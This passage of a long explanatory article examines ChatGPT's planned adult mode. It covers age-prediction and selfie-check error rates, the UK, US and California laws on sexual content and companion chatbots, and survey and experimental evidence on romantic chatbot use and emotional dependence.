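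The incident was embarrassing, but no evidence has emerged that anyone's selfie leaked. Fortune described the server as a government-authorised endpoint, while Persona says it was a separate test system that had never had a federal customer. The researcher accepted that this made the exposure less serious. Persona also said that no customer uses all 269 checks, in a reply that Malwarebytes added to *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). So the code shows which checks Persona can sell, and someone who takes a selfie for ChatGPT doesn't go through all of them.

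Public certificate records show that Persona has run a server with "openai-watchlistdb" in its address since November 2023, long before ChatGPT had age prediction. Song said the server compares names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, processes no faces and stores nothing. He also said that no OpenAI data goes through Persona to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office. The researcher could not verify any of this from outside, but noted that Song made the claims in writing, knowing they would become public.

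Sanctions screening is separate from an age check, and there is no evidence that a selfie taken for ChatGPT is used for it. Still, OpenAI doesn't mention the screening on its help pages about age, and users might reasonably want to know about it before sending the same contractor their passport. Nine of the researcher's eighteen original questions received no answer. Song answered another only in part, explaining how long Persona keeps data on people who fail a screening but not whether police can get it.

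Some of the suspicion concerned Persona's investors, who include Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Persona told Biometric Update that Thiel has no role in the company and that it has no business relationship with Palantir. Song also described a better arrangement, in which Persona would briefly know who a person is but not what they are doing online. That would be valuable for an adult mode, though it wouldn't hide anything from OpenAI.

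A breach at the chat platform Discord was far more serious for the people affected. In October 2025, Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of government identity documents from about 70,000 users, according to The Record. The company blamed an outside customer-service provider, which had used the photos to review appeals about age. Discord said its own systems had not been attacked directly and that the hackers' larger numbers were false and part of an extortion attempt.

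The stolen photos came from the same stage of the process, when people appeal a wrong result from the first check, though the provider was not Persona. Discord later tried Persona, then ended the experiment in the week after the source-map report.

In *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that smaller chatbot companies might use information from age checks to target advertising. It also quotes the European Data Protection Board's principle that age assurance should be "the least intrusive possible". Predicting age avoids collecting documents, but it requires continuous analysis of how everyone uses the service, so it isn't obviously less intrusive than checking documents.

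### Why British law exempts written erotica

Part 5 of Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* covers pornography that providers publish themselves, and its age-check duties have applied since 17 January 2025. *Age Assurance under Part 5 OSA* (2026), by the law firm Bristows, explains that content is pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that someone produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal. Much of the text adult mode would have produced fits that description.

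The Act also covers generative AI. A provider counts as publishing whatever its automated tools display, including pornographic content generated in response to a prompt, even if only one user sees it for a moment. But the Act exempts content that "consists only of text". Adding an emoji, or a GIF that isn't itself pornographic, doesn't remove the exemption.

OpenAI would need age checks that are "highly effective" at identifying children if ChatGPT drew an explicit scene for a British user, but not if it described the same scene in words. Parliament had little reason to put novels and fan-fiction archives behind identity checks. The exemption for text fits interactive role play less well, because the reader is taking part.

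Ofcom, which enforces the Act, describes the duty in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) as covering pornographic images, video or audio, "including via chatbots". A sexual story that ChatGPT read aloud might therefore have needed an age check that the written version didn't. This may be one reason OpenAI planned to leave voice out of adult mode, although none of the inside accounts mentions British law.

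If the duty had applied, using age prediction to control access would have been risky. Ofcom's January 2025 guidance lists methods that can be highly effective, including matching a person to a photo ID and estimating age from a face. The list isn't exhaustive, but it includes nothing like predicting age from how someone uses a chatbot. OpenAI would also have had to keep a written record of its methods, publish a summary and show how it had considered users' privacy.

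Other duties in the Act apply to services that search several websites or let users share content with each other. ChatGPT does both, through web search and group chats, so parts of it are probably covered. These services must protect children from pornography, but the Act has a similar exemption for text here, so a purely written adult mode would have avoided these specific rules on pornography too.

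Ofcom has begun to apply the pornography duty to chatbots. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* reports that Ofcom is investigating whether Novi's age checks comply. Novi's character chatbots had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025 and between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain. In a statement on its separate investigation of X, Ofcom said it was considering whether to investigate xAI, the provider of the standalone Grok service, over the same duty.

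### American pornography laws after Paxton

About half of the American states require pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and NYU Stern calls these laws a patchwork. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law, H.B. 1181, by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025.

The central question in the case was how strictly judges should examine such a law. Adults have a constitutional right to see sexual material that isn't legally obscene, and an age check makes that harder. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the law burdened adults only as a side effect of keeping minors out. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wanted strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive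 law would work as well.

The ruling made it much safer for states to pass and enforce such laws, but it didn't extend them to every site with some sexual content. The Texas law applies to a commercial website if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. Many other states copied that threshold, but Kansas lowered it to a quarter.

A threshold like this is hard to apply to a chatbot, because there is no catalogue to count. ChatGPT writes each reply on request, so a court might look at all its replies, at the replies to one user, or at what it could write if asked. Looking at all replies is the most natural approach for a law about whole websites. By that measure, even a popular adult mode would almost certainly have stayed far below a third, because people also use ChatGPT for homework, programming and work emails. A chatbot sold for sexual role play could easily exceed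 a third.

These laws therefore affect a separate erotic app more than they affect a sexual setting in a general app, although critics of "pornification" had the setting in mind.

OpenAI could not have relied on the one-third threshold everywhere, because South Dakota and Wyoming passed laws in 2025 without one. South Dakota's law covers sites that provide material harmful to minors in the regular course of business, which might well include ChatGPT with a permanent adult mode. The American definitions also lack the British Act's blanket exemption for text. Texas's definition refers to "descriptions" of sexual acts, though nobody has yet tested how that applies to a chatbot's prose.

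If such a law applied, it could also affect which age-check method OpenAI chooses. Texas accepts digital identification, government documents, or a commercially reasonable method based on transactional data, such as mortgage or employment records. That list does not include a selfie alone, and a prediction from chat habits probably would not qualify. Texas also forbids the site and its contractor to retain identifying information, which would be hard to reconcile with keeping a document for up to seven days.

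### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 regulates chatbots directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, the day before Altman announced erotica for verified adults, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT has other uses too. It can remember earlier conversations, and some people treat it as a partner, so it probably meets the definition even without an adult mode.

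Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The law's provisions on sex are narrow and, like Britain's, focus on images. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Neither rule clearly covers a written sex scene between fictional characters.

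SB 243 doesn't require an age check either. Its duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, and it is unclear whether predicting that someone is probably 15 counts as knowledge. If it does, a company that never estimates ages would have fewer duties than one that does, which would give companies a reason not to try. OpenAI already applies protections based on its predictions, so it would have trouble arguing that they give it no knowledge of a user's age.

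### Britain's plan for sexual chatbots

In June 2026 the British government proposed to go further in *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026). It promised to bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content. Other chatbots would have to keep children away from any feature meant for explicit sexual content or sexual role play.

Naughty chats would clearly be such a feature if it permitted what Altman promised. The summary of the plan doesn't distinguish text from images, and exempting text would defeat much of the plan's purpose, since sexual role play with a chatbot is largely written. The detailed regulations could still define the scope differently.

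Critics doubt that sex and romance are the right target for regulation. McStay, in *Intimate Functionality* (2026), argues that teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. The law firm CMS reports a related objection, that a ban on chatbots with a mainly sexual or romantic purpose may miss general companion apps on which users can become emotionally dependent. Both objections suggest that a government could regulate the setting strictly without solving most of the attachment problem, though neither is a reason to let children use an adult mode.

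The plan is not yet law. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, ministers intend to put the first regulations on children's online safety before Parliament by the end of 2026, and the changes would take effect in spring 2027. That timetable is mainly for the ban on social media for under-16s, so the chatbot rules could come later.

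According to CMS, the proposal would require a mainstream chatbot to verify that a user is over 18 before enabling any sexually explicit feature. The government's own document uses the looser term "effective age assurance", which could include estimating age from a face. Under either wording, OpenAI would take a considerable risk if it revived Naughty chats in Britain and relied only on age prediction.

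## How often age checks fail

If OpenAI had relied on age prediction to keep minors out of Naughty chats, the model's mistakes would have determined how many got in. OpenAI has not published an error rate, though it promised in its January 2026 announcement to keep improving the model's accuracy. In March 2026, newspaper reports on the company's internal troubles revealed two numbers.

### The 12% and 10% figures

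The Wall Street Journal reported that the age check at one point wrongly treated about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget kept "at one point", and The Decoder wrote "at times". Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, left out the qualification, which makes a result from one moment sound like the system's normal performance. The model may have improved since that test, or done worse when used with the general public. Engadget, The Decoder and Keegan do not give the test's date, the number of user accounts tested or the ages of the minors.

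How OpenAI measured the rate is also unclear. A company can only count misses among accounts whose owners' real ages it knows. Teenagers who gave an honest birth date are easy to identify, but ChatGPT already gives them the teen version. Age prediction matters most for teenagers who lied, who are the hardest to identify for a test. If they are older on average, or use ChatGPT more like adults do, the miss rate among them could be well above 12%.

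The Financial Times figure is vaguer. The Next Web reports it as an error rate of about 10% in internal testing and takes it to mean that the system could misclassify one user in ten. It could be a later miss rate, a false alarm rate (the share of adults wrongly treated as minors), or the share of all users misclassified.

An overall error rate would show very little about accuracy for minors, because they are a small share of ChatGPT's users. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and press accounts of the Journal's report put the number under 18 at about 100 million, or one in eight. A model that classified every user as an adult would miss every minor but have an overall error rate of only 12.5%.

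The two figures could both be correct. With these user numbers, a system that mistook 12% of minors for adults and just under 10% of adults for minors would misclassify 10% of all users. But nothing in the coverage shows that the Financial Times' sources meant this.

### How the threshold trades one error for the other

A prediction model of this kind usually gives each account a score, such as an estimated probability that the owner is under 18. The company then picks a threshold and treats every account that scores above it as a minor's.

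Suppose OpenAI set the threshold at 50%. ChatGPT would miss a 16-year-old whose account scored 40%. Lowering the threshold to 30% would catch that teenager, but it would also flag every adult who scored between 30% and 50%. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

The 12% figure is hard to judge without the false alarm rate from the same test, which is the share of adults misclassified as minors. OpenAI could have reduced the 12% to zero by treating everyone as a minor, or halved it by misclassifying an unknown number of additional adults. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the figure came from a good model with a lenient threshold or a poor one with a strict threshold.

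OpenAI chooses the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age, which amounts to a strict threshold. If it already did so during the test, the missed 12% were minors whose accounts looked convincingly adult, and a slightly stricter threshold would not have caught many of them.

### A worked example

At a 12% miss rate, ChatGPT would treat 12 million out of 100 million minors as adults and correctly place the other 88 million in the teen version.

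Twelve million is probably too high an estimate of age prediction's effect, because some of the 100 million will have given their real age. If half of them had, and the 12% applied only to the other half, the number would be 6 million. The calculation below uses 12 million for simplicity.

The remaining 700 million weekly users are adults. OpenAI has not disclosed how many of them it flags, so the false alarm rates in this table are assumptions.

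| Assumed false alarm rate | Adults in the teen version | Adults as a share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 million | 7% |
| 5% | 35 million | 28% |
| 10% | 70 million | 44% |

Adults outnumber minors seven to one, so even a modest false alarm rate would put many adults in the teen version. At a 5% rate, more than a quarter of the accounts there would belong to adults, and at about 12.6%, most would.

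Because adults far outnumber minors, catching more minors also means wrongly restricting many more adults. If a stricter threshold cut the miss rate from 12% to 6% but raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, ChatGPT would catch 6 million more minors and wrongly restrict 35 million more adults, or nearly six adults for each extra minor. That tradeoff may be justified to keep children out of an erotic mode, particularly if the adults can fix the mistake in a few minutes, but a company could understandably hesitate to make it.

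### Australia's test of Persona

Outsiders have tested Persona's selfie check, which ChatGPT uses to correct wrong age predictions, much more openly than the prediction model. The *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025), from the Australian government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial, covers tests of Persona between April and June 2025. The testers sent Persona's software more than 1,100 selfies of people aged 14 to 23, plus other images from schools, and compared its estimates with the people's real ages.

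| Real age | Images | Result at an 18+ gate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 211 | 4.7% wrongly passed |
| 14 | 226 | 7.5% wrongly passed |
| 15 | 72 | 9.7% wrongly passed |
| 16 | 135 | 34.1% wrongly passed |
| 17 | 167 | 52.7% wrongly passed |
| 18 | 360 | 26.1% wrongly rejected |
| 19 | 353 | 36.5% wrongly rejected |
| 20 | 204 | 25.5% wrongly rejected |
| 21 | 48 | 4.2% wrongly rejected |

The software passed more than half of the 17-year-olds, although its average error for that age was only about a year and a half. An error of that size hardly matters for a 12-year-old or a 30-year-old, but it is enough for a 17-year-old to pass as an adult. Oddly, the software rejected 19-year-olds more often than 18-year-olds. Each group had about 350 images, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the photos probably differed in some way.

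These figures are for the software without a buffer, a safety margin that a company adds to the age limit. With a three-year buffer, an 18+ gate passes only people who look at least 21 and requires stronger evidence from everyone else. The testers left the buffer out to see how the estimates performed alone. Persona recommends a buffer of 2.5 to 3 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether ChatGPT's check has one, so the table may make that check look worse than it is.

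The results also differed by skin tone. At the 18+ gate, Persona's software wrongly passed 13.6% of minors with the lightest skin and 22.9% of those with the darkest. It wrongly rejected 27.8% of adults with the lightest skin and 9.9% of those with the darkest. The software may tend to estimate higher ages for darker-skinned people, which would explain both differences. But the darkest group had only 206 images, and differences in the mix of ages between groups could explain part of the gap.

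In a separate manual test, the software misjudged a Torres Strait Islander user's age by three to four years. Persona also mentions that during the trial it estimated one 15-year-old Indigenous participant to be 62, an error far too large for a three-year buffer to catch.

### The argument over the trial

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* presents the result as proof that age checks are practical and achievable.

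The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* (2025) pools the results of six facial systems at a 16+ gate. The systems wrongly passed 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 25% of children under 13. The trial excluded two providers from this calculation for consistently poor results, so the average for all the systems tested would have been worse. *Part D* also contains careless errors. Its text gives the share of 17-year-olds wrongly rejected at this gate as 2.6%, but its table gives 8.7%. The figures in the text seem to come from the wrong columns.

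The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, re-analysed the data and concluded that the trial had found no commercially viable system that met real-world requirements. It pointed to one system that would treat more than 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. Persona's system let none of the 22 ten-year-olds through the 16+ gate. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia also objects to "significant gaps and margins of error".

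Much of this disagreement is about what facial estimation is for. The trial's evaluators wrote that expecting it to enforce an exact age limit is a "fundamental misunderstanding" of what it can do. They recommended a buffer of two or three years, with another kind of check for people who fall inside it. A selfie can't separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, as the critics say, but the evaluators are right that at least the better systems can separate most 14-year-olds from most 25-year-olds. An adult mode would have needed to separate people just under 18 from those just over it, which is where selfies work worst, because older teenagers are presumably the minors most likely to want to use it.

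### What NIST measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a larger and stricter test. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age estimation software on about eleven million government photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. They have kept adding algorithms, and their August 2025 update covers 33. None is listed under Persona's name, although Persona names NIST as one of its outside evaluators.

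The researchers mostly tested Challenge 25, an 18+ age check with a seven-year buffer. It passes people who look 25 or older and sends everyone else to another check. On the immigration office photos, the best algorithm wrongly passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds and the worst passed 52%. Raising the limit to 28 reduced the best algorithm's rate to 0.7%. With good software, a large buffer therefore lets few 17-year-olds through, but it does this by sending nearly all young adults to the second check.

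Error rates in this test also differed widely between groups. An algorithm from Regula, one of the most accurate tested, wrongly passed 2.4% of 17-year-olds overall under Challenge 25. Its rate was about 7% for girls born in East Africa and zero for boys born in Eastern Europe. Most of the algorithms wrongly passed girls more often than boys. Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and did not try to measure skin tone, so their results can't directly confirm the Australian ones.

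Photo quality also matters. Many algorithms did worse on the border photos, which officers took with a webcam, than on the immigration office photos. A selfie taken in a bedroom at night is probably closer in quality to the webcam photos, though an app can prompt the user to retake it in better light, which the test did not allow for.

The software is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers a May 2026 update in which the company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate under Challenge 25, at 1.7%. An Entrust algorithm wrongly rejected 6% of women and 12.8% of men. The article doesn't give the ages for these rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for 17-year-olds.

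### An opt-in switch and a second check

Naughty chats was apparently an opt-in setting, so a minor whom ChatGPT mistook for an adult would still have had to find it and turn it on. Engadget wrote that a 12% miss rate would have meant millions of minors accessing erotic chats, but that would be true only if millions of them had turned the setting on.

Nobody knows how many of the 12 million minors would have turned the setting on. If we assume one in five, 2.4 million would have reached the feature. That is far fewer than 12 million, but only because the rest weren't interested. The switch wouldn't have stopped anyone who wanted to get in, and publicity about the feature could have raised the share quickly.

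A second check would have reduced the number further. In the Australian tests, Persona's software without a buffer wrongly passed about 22% of minors, counting each year of age from 13 to 17 equally. At that rate, roughly 520,000 of the 2.4 million would have got through. If all 2.4 million had been 17, nearly 1.3 million would have got through. With a Challenge 25 policy and software as good as the best in NIST's 2025 results, the figure would have been under 50,000 even if all had been 17.

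These calculations assume that the two checks fail independently, which is optimistic. Both are more likely to misclassify a 17-year-old than a 13-year-old, so the minors the prediction model misses will tend to be those who look old enough to pass the selfie check.

With such a large buffer, nearly everyone aged 18 to 20 would have needed an identity document. According to Persona's own figures, its software estimates that only about 2% of people that age are 25 or older. Persona also reports that 0% of minors passed the 25 limit. That is hard to reconcile with the 15-year-old whose age its software estimated as 62, unless the company rounded the figure or used different data.

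A second check keeps out more minors only if users have to pass both. ChatGPT currently uses the selfie check as an appeal, so an account gets the adult version if either the prediction model or Persona classifies the user as an adult. This lets adults who were wrongly flagged correct the error, but it also gives correctly flagged minors another chance. If one in twenty of the 88 million flagged minors tried the selfie check and 22% of those passed, nearly a million would get the adult version. OpenAI can limit this by asking for documents, adding a buffer or restricting who may appeal, and it has already made appeals unavailable to some accounts.

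The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part F* examines how multi-step systems can reduce error rates. For an adult mode, the safest order would have been to first require a prediction that the user is an adult, then run an age check with a large buffer above the minimum age, and ask for documents from anyone who looked too young.

### Inferring age from behaviour

ChatGPT's prediction model estimates age from how people use their accounts, so none of the facial tests measures it. There is much less evidence on this method.

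The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E* concluded that age can be inferred from existing information, such as electoral enrolment, school year and transaction history. These are much stronger evidence of age than the conversation topics and hours of use that ChatGPT's model relies on. A person on the electoral roll is almost certainly near or above voting age, but adults also ask homework questions. The trial's favourable conclusion therefore doesn't apply to ChatGPT's model. The trial also ended months before OpenAI launched age prediction.

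No one appears to have independently tested the accuracy of ChatGPT's age-prediction model. A tester can send a thousand selfies to facial age-estimation software in an afternoon, but a similar test of age prediction would require a thousand real accounts with months of history and proven ages, and probably OpenAI's cooperation.

Errors near 18 are likely to be a problem here too, because behaviour doesn't change on a birthday. Two classmates in their last year of school, one 17 and the other 18, can have the same homework and timetable. The model may rate a 17-year-old who has left school and works full time as more likely to be an adult than a 19-year-old student. It could also wrongly flag some groups of adults more often than others, such as night-shift workers or people who write simple English as a second language. These are guesses, but OpenAI has published nothing that rules them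 out.

Behaviour has one advantage over a selfie in that it provides more evidence of age over time. A model that misses a 15-year-old in the first week may identify the same user after three months of chats about schoolwork. OpenAI does revise its predictions, but each revision could also move an adult into the teen version by mistake.

### Getting round the check

Tests measure error rates among people who take the age check honestly. OpenAI's advisers were at least as worried about minors who would cheat, and in its January announcement the company acknowledged attempts to bypass its safeguards.

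The simplest ways to get past an age check require no technical skill. A teenager can use an adult's account, or persuade an adult friend or sibling to take the selfie. More accurate age estimation wouldn't stop the second method, because the face in the selfie is an adult's. Matching the face to an identity document doesn't help either if the same adult provides both.

The evidence on technical tricks is more reassuring. In the Australian trial, Persona's system passed tests in which testers held up a picture instead of a live face, used deepfake software or used an AI-generated image. However, the results list one pass for each kind of attack without giving the number of attempts, so they don't show how often a determined person would succeed. The trial also didn't test Persona with mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary users and might have found weaknesses that a laboratory test misses.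 Hanaoka and colleagues did not evaluate disguises, cosmetics or other attempts at deception.

There is no measured evasion rate to add to the miss rates. If any minors cheat successfully, the share who get past a check must be higher than the error rate for minors who don't cheat, and some would have had a strong motive to cheat for access to an erotic feature. The prediction model may be harder to fool than the selfie check, because a teenager would have to behave like an adult for months rather than get an adult to pose for a selfie.

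### Adults in the teen version

Soon after the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that more than a few adult subscribers had been placed in the teen version, and that such complaints had begun during testing before the wider launch. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers might trigger the system, and that even long-time subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could be affected.

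Many of the complaints were about the selfie check for adults wrongly flagged as teens. According to TechRadar, one Reddit user threatened to cancel a subscription and delete the account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Another called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies". Some users suspected that OpenAI was preparing to demand full identification from everyone, but the article offers no evidence for that. Flagged adults can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on, but those who refuse the selfie on principle stay misclassified.

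OpenAI says on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect", but the complaints on Reddit aren't enough to estimate how often it fails. A false alarm rate of 1% would put about 7 million adults in the teen version, which is more than enough people to produce those complaints, so the rate could be 1% or 10%.

Complaints also reveal one kind of error more than the other. An adult who loses access to something will often complain, while a 15-year-old who has the adult version has good reason to keep quiet. A company that adjusted its threshold in response to complaints would gradually loosen it and miss more minors, without hearing about them.

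### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI claims that its system performs to industry standards, but it did not name a standard or a competitor. OpenAI's 12% miss rate looks respectable next to that of Persona's selfie software, which passed about 22% of minors in the Australian tests when used without a buffer, but poor next to those of the better facial systems under Challenge 25. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the ages of the minors in OpenAI's test are unknown, and a test with many 13-year-olds is much easier than one with many 17-year-olds. The claim could be true, but no one can check it unless OpenAI publishes both error rates by age.

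OpenAI was right that no age check is foolproof. Shops sell alcohol to some 17-year-olds, but that is no reason to stop checking. How many mistakes are acceptable depends on their consequences. OpenAI launched its age prediction model to add protections for teenagers. When the model mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the teenager gets ordinary ChatGPT, which still refuses to write explicit sex scenes. If an adult mode had relied on the same model, that mistake would have given the teenager access to material that ChatGPT had never offered anyone. A 12% miss rate is tolerable when the model is used to add protections, because it still protects most of the teenagers who lied about their age, but it is much harder to defend when the model controls access to an adult mode.

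## What studies of users have found

OpenAI's well-being council feared that erotica would make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. There is still little evidence on whether it would. Researchers have studied people who treat chatbots as friends or partners, but no published study seems to have compared how attached adults become when some are given a chatbot that writes erotica and others the same chatbot without it.

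### How many adults do this

Depending on the survey, about 2% to 28% of American adults have had some kind of romantic or sexual involvement with a chatbot.

The lowest figure comes from *The Rise of AI Companions*, a May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. In the previous six months, 27% of adult internet users had turned to a language model for at least one social or emotional purpose, including amusing themselves. Only 9% of that group had used one for romantic chat, or about 2.4% of adult internet users. According to Newsday, about 1,000 people were asked the detailed questions, so the romantic group included only about 90 people.

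Other pollsters asked different questions. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) covers feelings of connection, and Talker Research's *Poll* covers flirtatious and sexual conversations. PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* describes a survey on chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. It reports that 7% of adults had masturbated during such chats, which may be the closest measure in these polls of the use adult mode would have served. The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* reports the highest figure.

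| Survey | What people reported | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center | Romantic chat with a language model in the past six months | About 2.4% of internet users |
| Verasight | Ever feeling an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | 6% |
| Talker Research | A romantic or sexual conversation with a chatbot | 11% |
| PsyPost | Ever chatting with a bot that simulates a romantic partner | 19% |
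| The Independent | An "intimate or romantic relationship" with a chatbot | 28% |

These figures can't all be right for the whole population. Relationships should be rarer than conversations, but more than twice as many people reported a relationship. Either the people in the 28% survey were unrepresentative or many of them interpreted the phrase loosely.

The polls agree more closely about young adults. Talker Research found that 27% of Gen Z had had such conversations, against 2% of baby boomers, and PsyPost puts the figure at over a quarter for people aged 18 to 29. But most people who try a companion app don't seem to keep using it often. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of adults had tried one, but only 8% called themselves frequent users.

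### Why chat logs give other answers

Analyses of what people type into ChatGPT suggest that romance is very rare. OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT use in 2025, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of usage under "expressing", a broad category that includes personal reflection and play. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports from the same study that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%.

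The 0.4% is a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many people role-played. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.4% is 10 million messages. If everyone who role-played on a given day sent 50 messages, that would be 200,000 people, but if they sent five each, it would be 2 million. Much of this role-play was presumably not sexual, and some flirtation may have been counted in other categories. ChatGPT also normally refused to write explicit scenes, so people who wanted them had reason to go elsewhere. The study therefore provides little evidence of how many users would have turned on an adult mode.

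In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a fifth of people who used chatbots for mental health support had discussed intimacy or sexuality with them. Many were probably asking for advice, which ChatGPT already gives, rather than having a sexual chat.

For teenagers the pattern is reversed, and logs show more than surveys. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media. Of these, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one at least a few times a month. But only 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious interactions, while 46% saw companions mainly as tools.

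The 72% is probably somewhat too high. The survey's definition allowed ChatGPT to count if a teenager used it as a companion, and Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. That confusion should affect the 8% less, because teenagers probably know whether they have flirted with a chatbot.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what young people typed into AI apps instead of asking them about their use. The text came from 3,363 young people between January and September 2025, on devices where a parent had installed monitoring software. A language model sorted the text by theme, and human coders checked samples of its work. About 16% of the young people had engaged in explicitly sexual role-play at least once, and 15% in romantic role-play, with some overlap between the two groups.

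The 8% and 16% figures differ partly because Robb and Mann counted all teenagers, while Maheux and colleagues counted only those who used AI apps. If everyone in the 8% was among the 72% who had tried companions, the share among users rises to 11%. Embarrassment probably explains some of the remaining gap, since teenagers may not admit to sexual role-play in a survey. The monitored group was also unusual, because some parents buy monitoring software when they are already worried.

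In the keystroke study, sexual role-play appeared in 11% to 19% of the daily records (one person's typing in one app on one day) from children under 12, but in no more than 8% of those from the two oldest groups. This complicates the assumption that 16- and 17-year-olds would be the minors most interested in an adult mode. The figures for the youngest children are uncertain because some ages were wrong and some families shared devices. If the pattern is real, it is slightly reassuring about selfie checks, which catch younger children more reliably, but not about the children's wellbeing.

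Most of this role-play took place in companion apps, but more than 100 of the young people used ChatGPT for romantic role-play. Maheux and colleagues could see what the users typed but not the replies, and they did not measure well-being, so they can't say whether anyone became dependent.

### Heavy users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for dependence in ChatGPT's logs. They used language models to label more than 3 million conversations for signs of, for example, loneliness or emotional dependence. They also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies.

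Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way. A small number of heavy users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence. An average over all users could therefore look harmless even if a few thousand people were in trouble. None of the classifiers' five broad categories was sex or romance, though.

In the logs, voice conversations set off most of the classifiers between three and ten times as often as text conversations. But when the same team assigned people to voice or text at random, the text users had the more emotional conversations. The most likely explanation is that people who want company tend to choose voice, while people with a document to edit choose text. Log data can therefore mislead about whether talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot.

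Surveys about erotica could mislead in the same way. If lonely people are more likely to seek out sexual chatbots, a survey will find that users of sexual chatbots are lonelier than other people, even if the chatbots didn't make them so. This could also explain the link in PsyPost's headline between romantic AI use and poorer mental health. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children, found that 54% of those who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. As Common Sense Media acknowledges, lonely children may be turning to AI for support.

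### The OpenAI and MIT experiment

Random assignment deals with this problem because chance decides who gets which chatbot. In the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three forms of chat with three kinds of topic. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Participants talked about whatever they liked, followed daily personal prompts (such as what they were most grateful for) or followed impersonal ones (such as how history had shaped technology).

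At the end, the researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. Dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. They also measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. The table gives the main regression coefficients, where a plus sign means a worse outcome.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
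|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between kinds of chat are small. The largest was 0.11 points of dependence, while participants' scores had a standard deviation of 0.73 after the first week. Personal conversation made people slightly less dependent than open-ended conversation, the opposite of what one would expect if intimacy alone caused dependence. But the personal conversations involved tasks such as reflecting on gratitude, which is not much like a romantic relationship.

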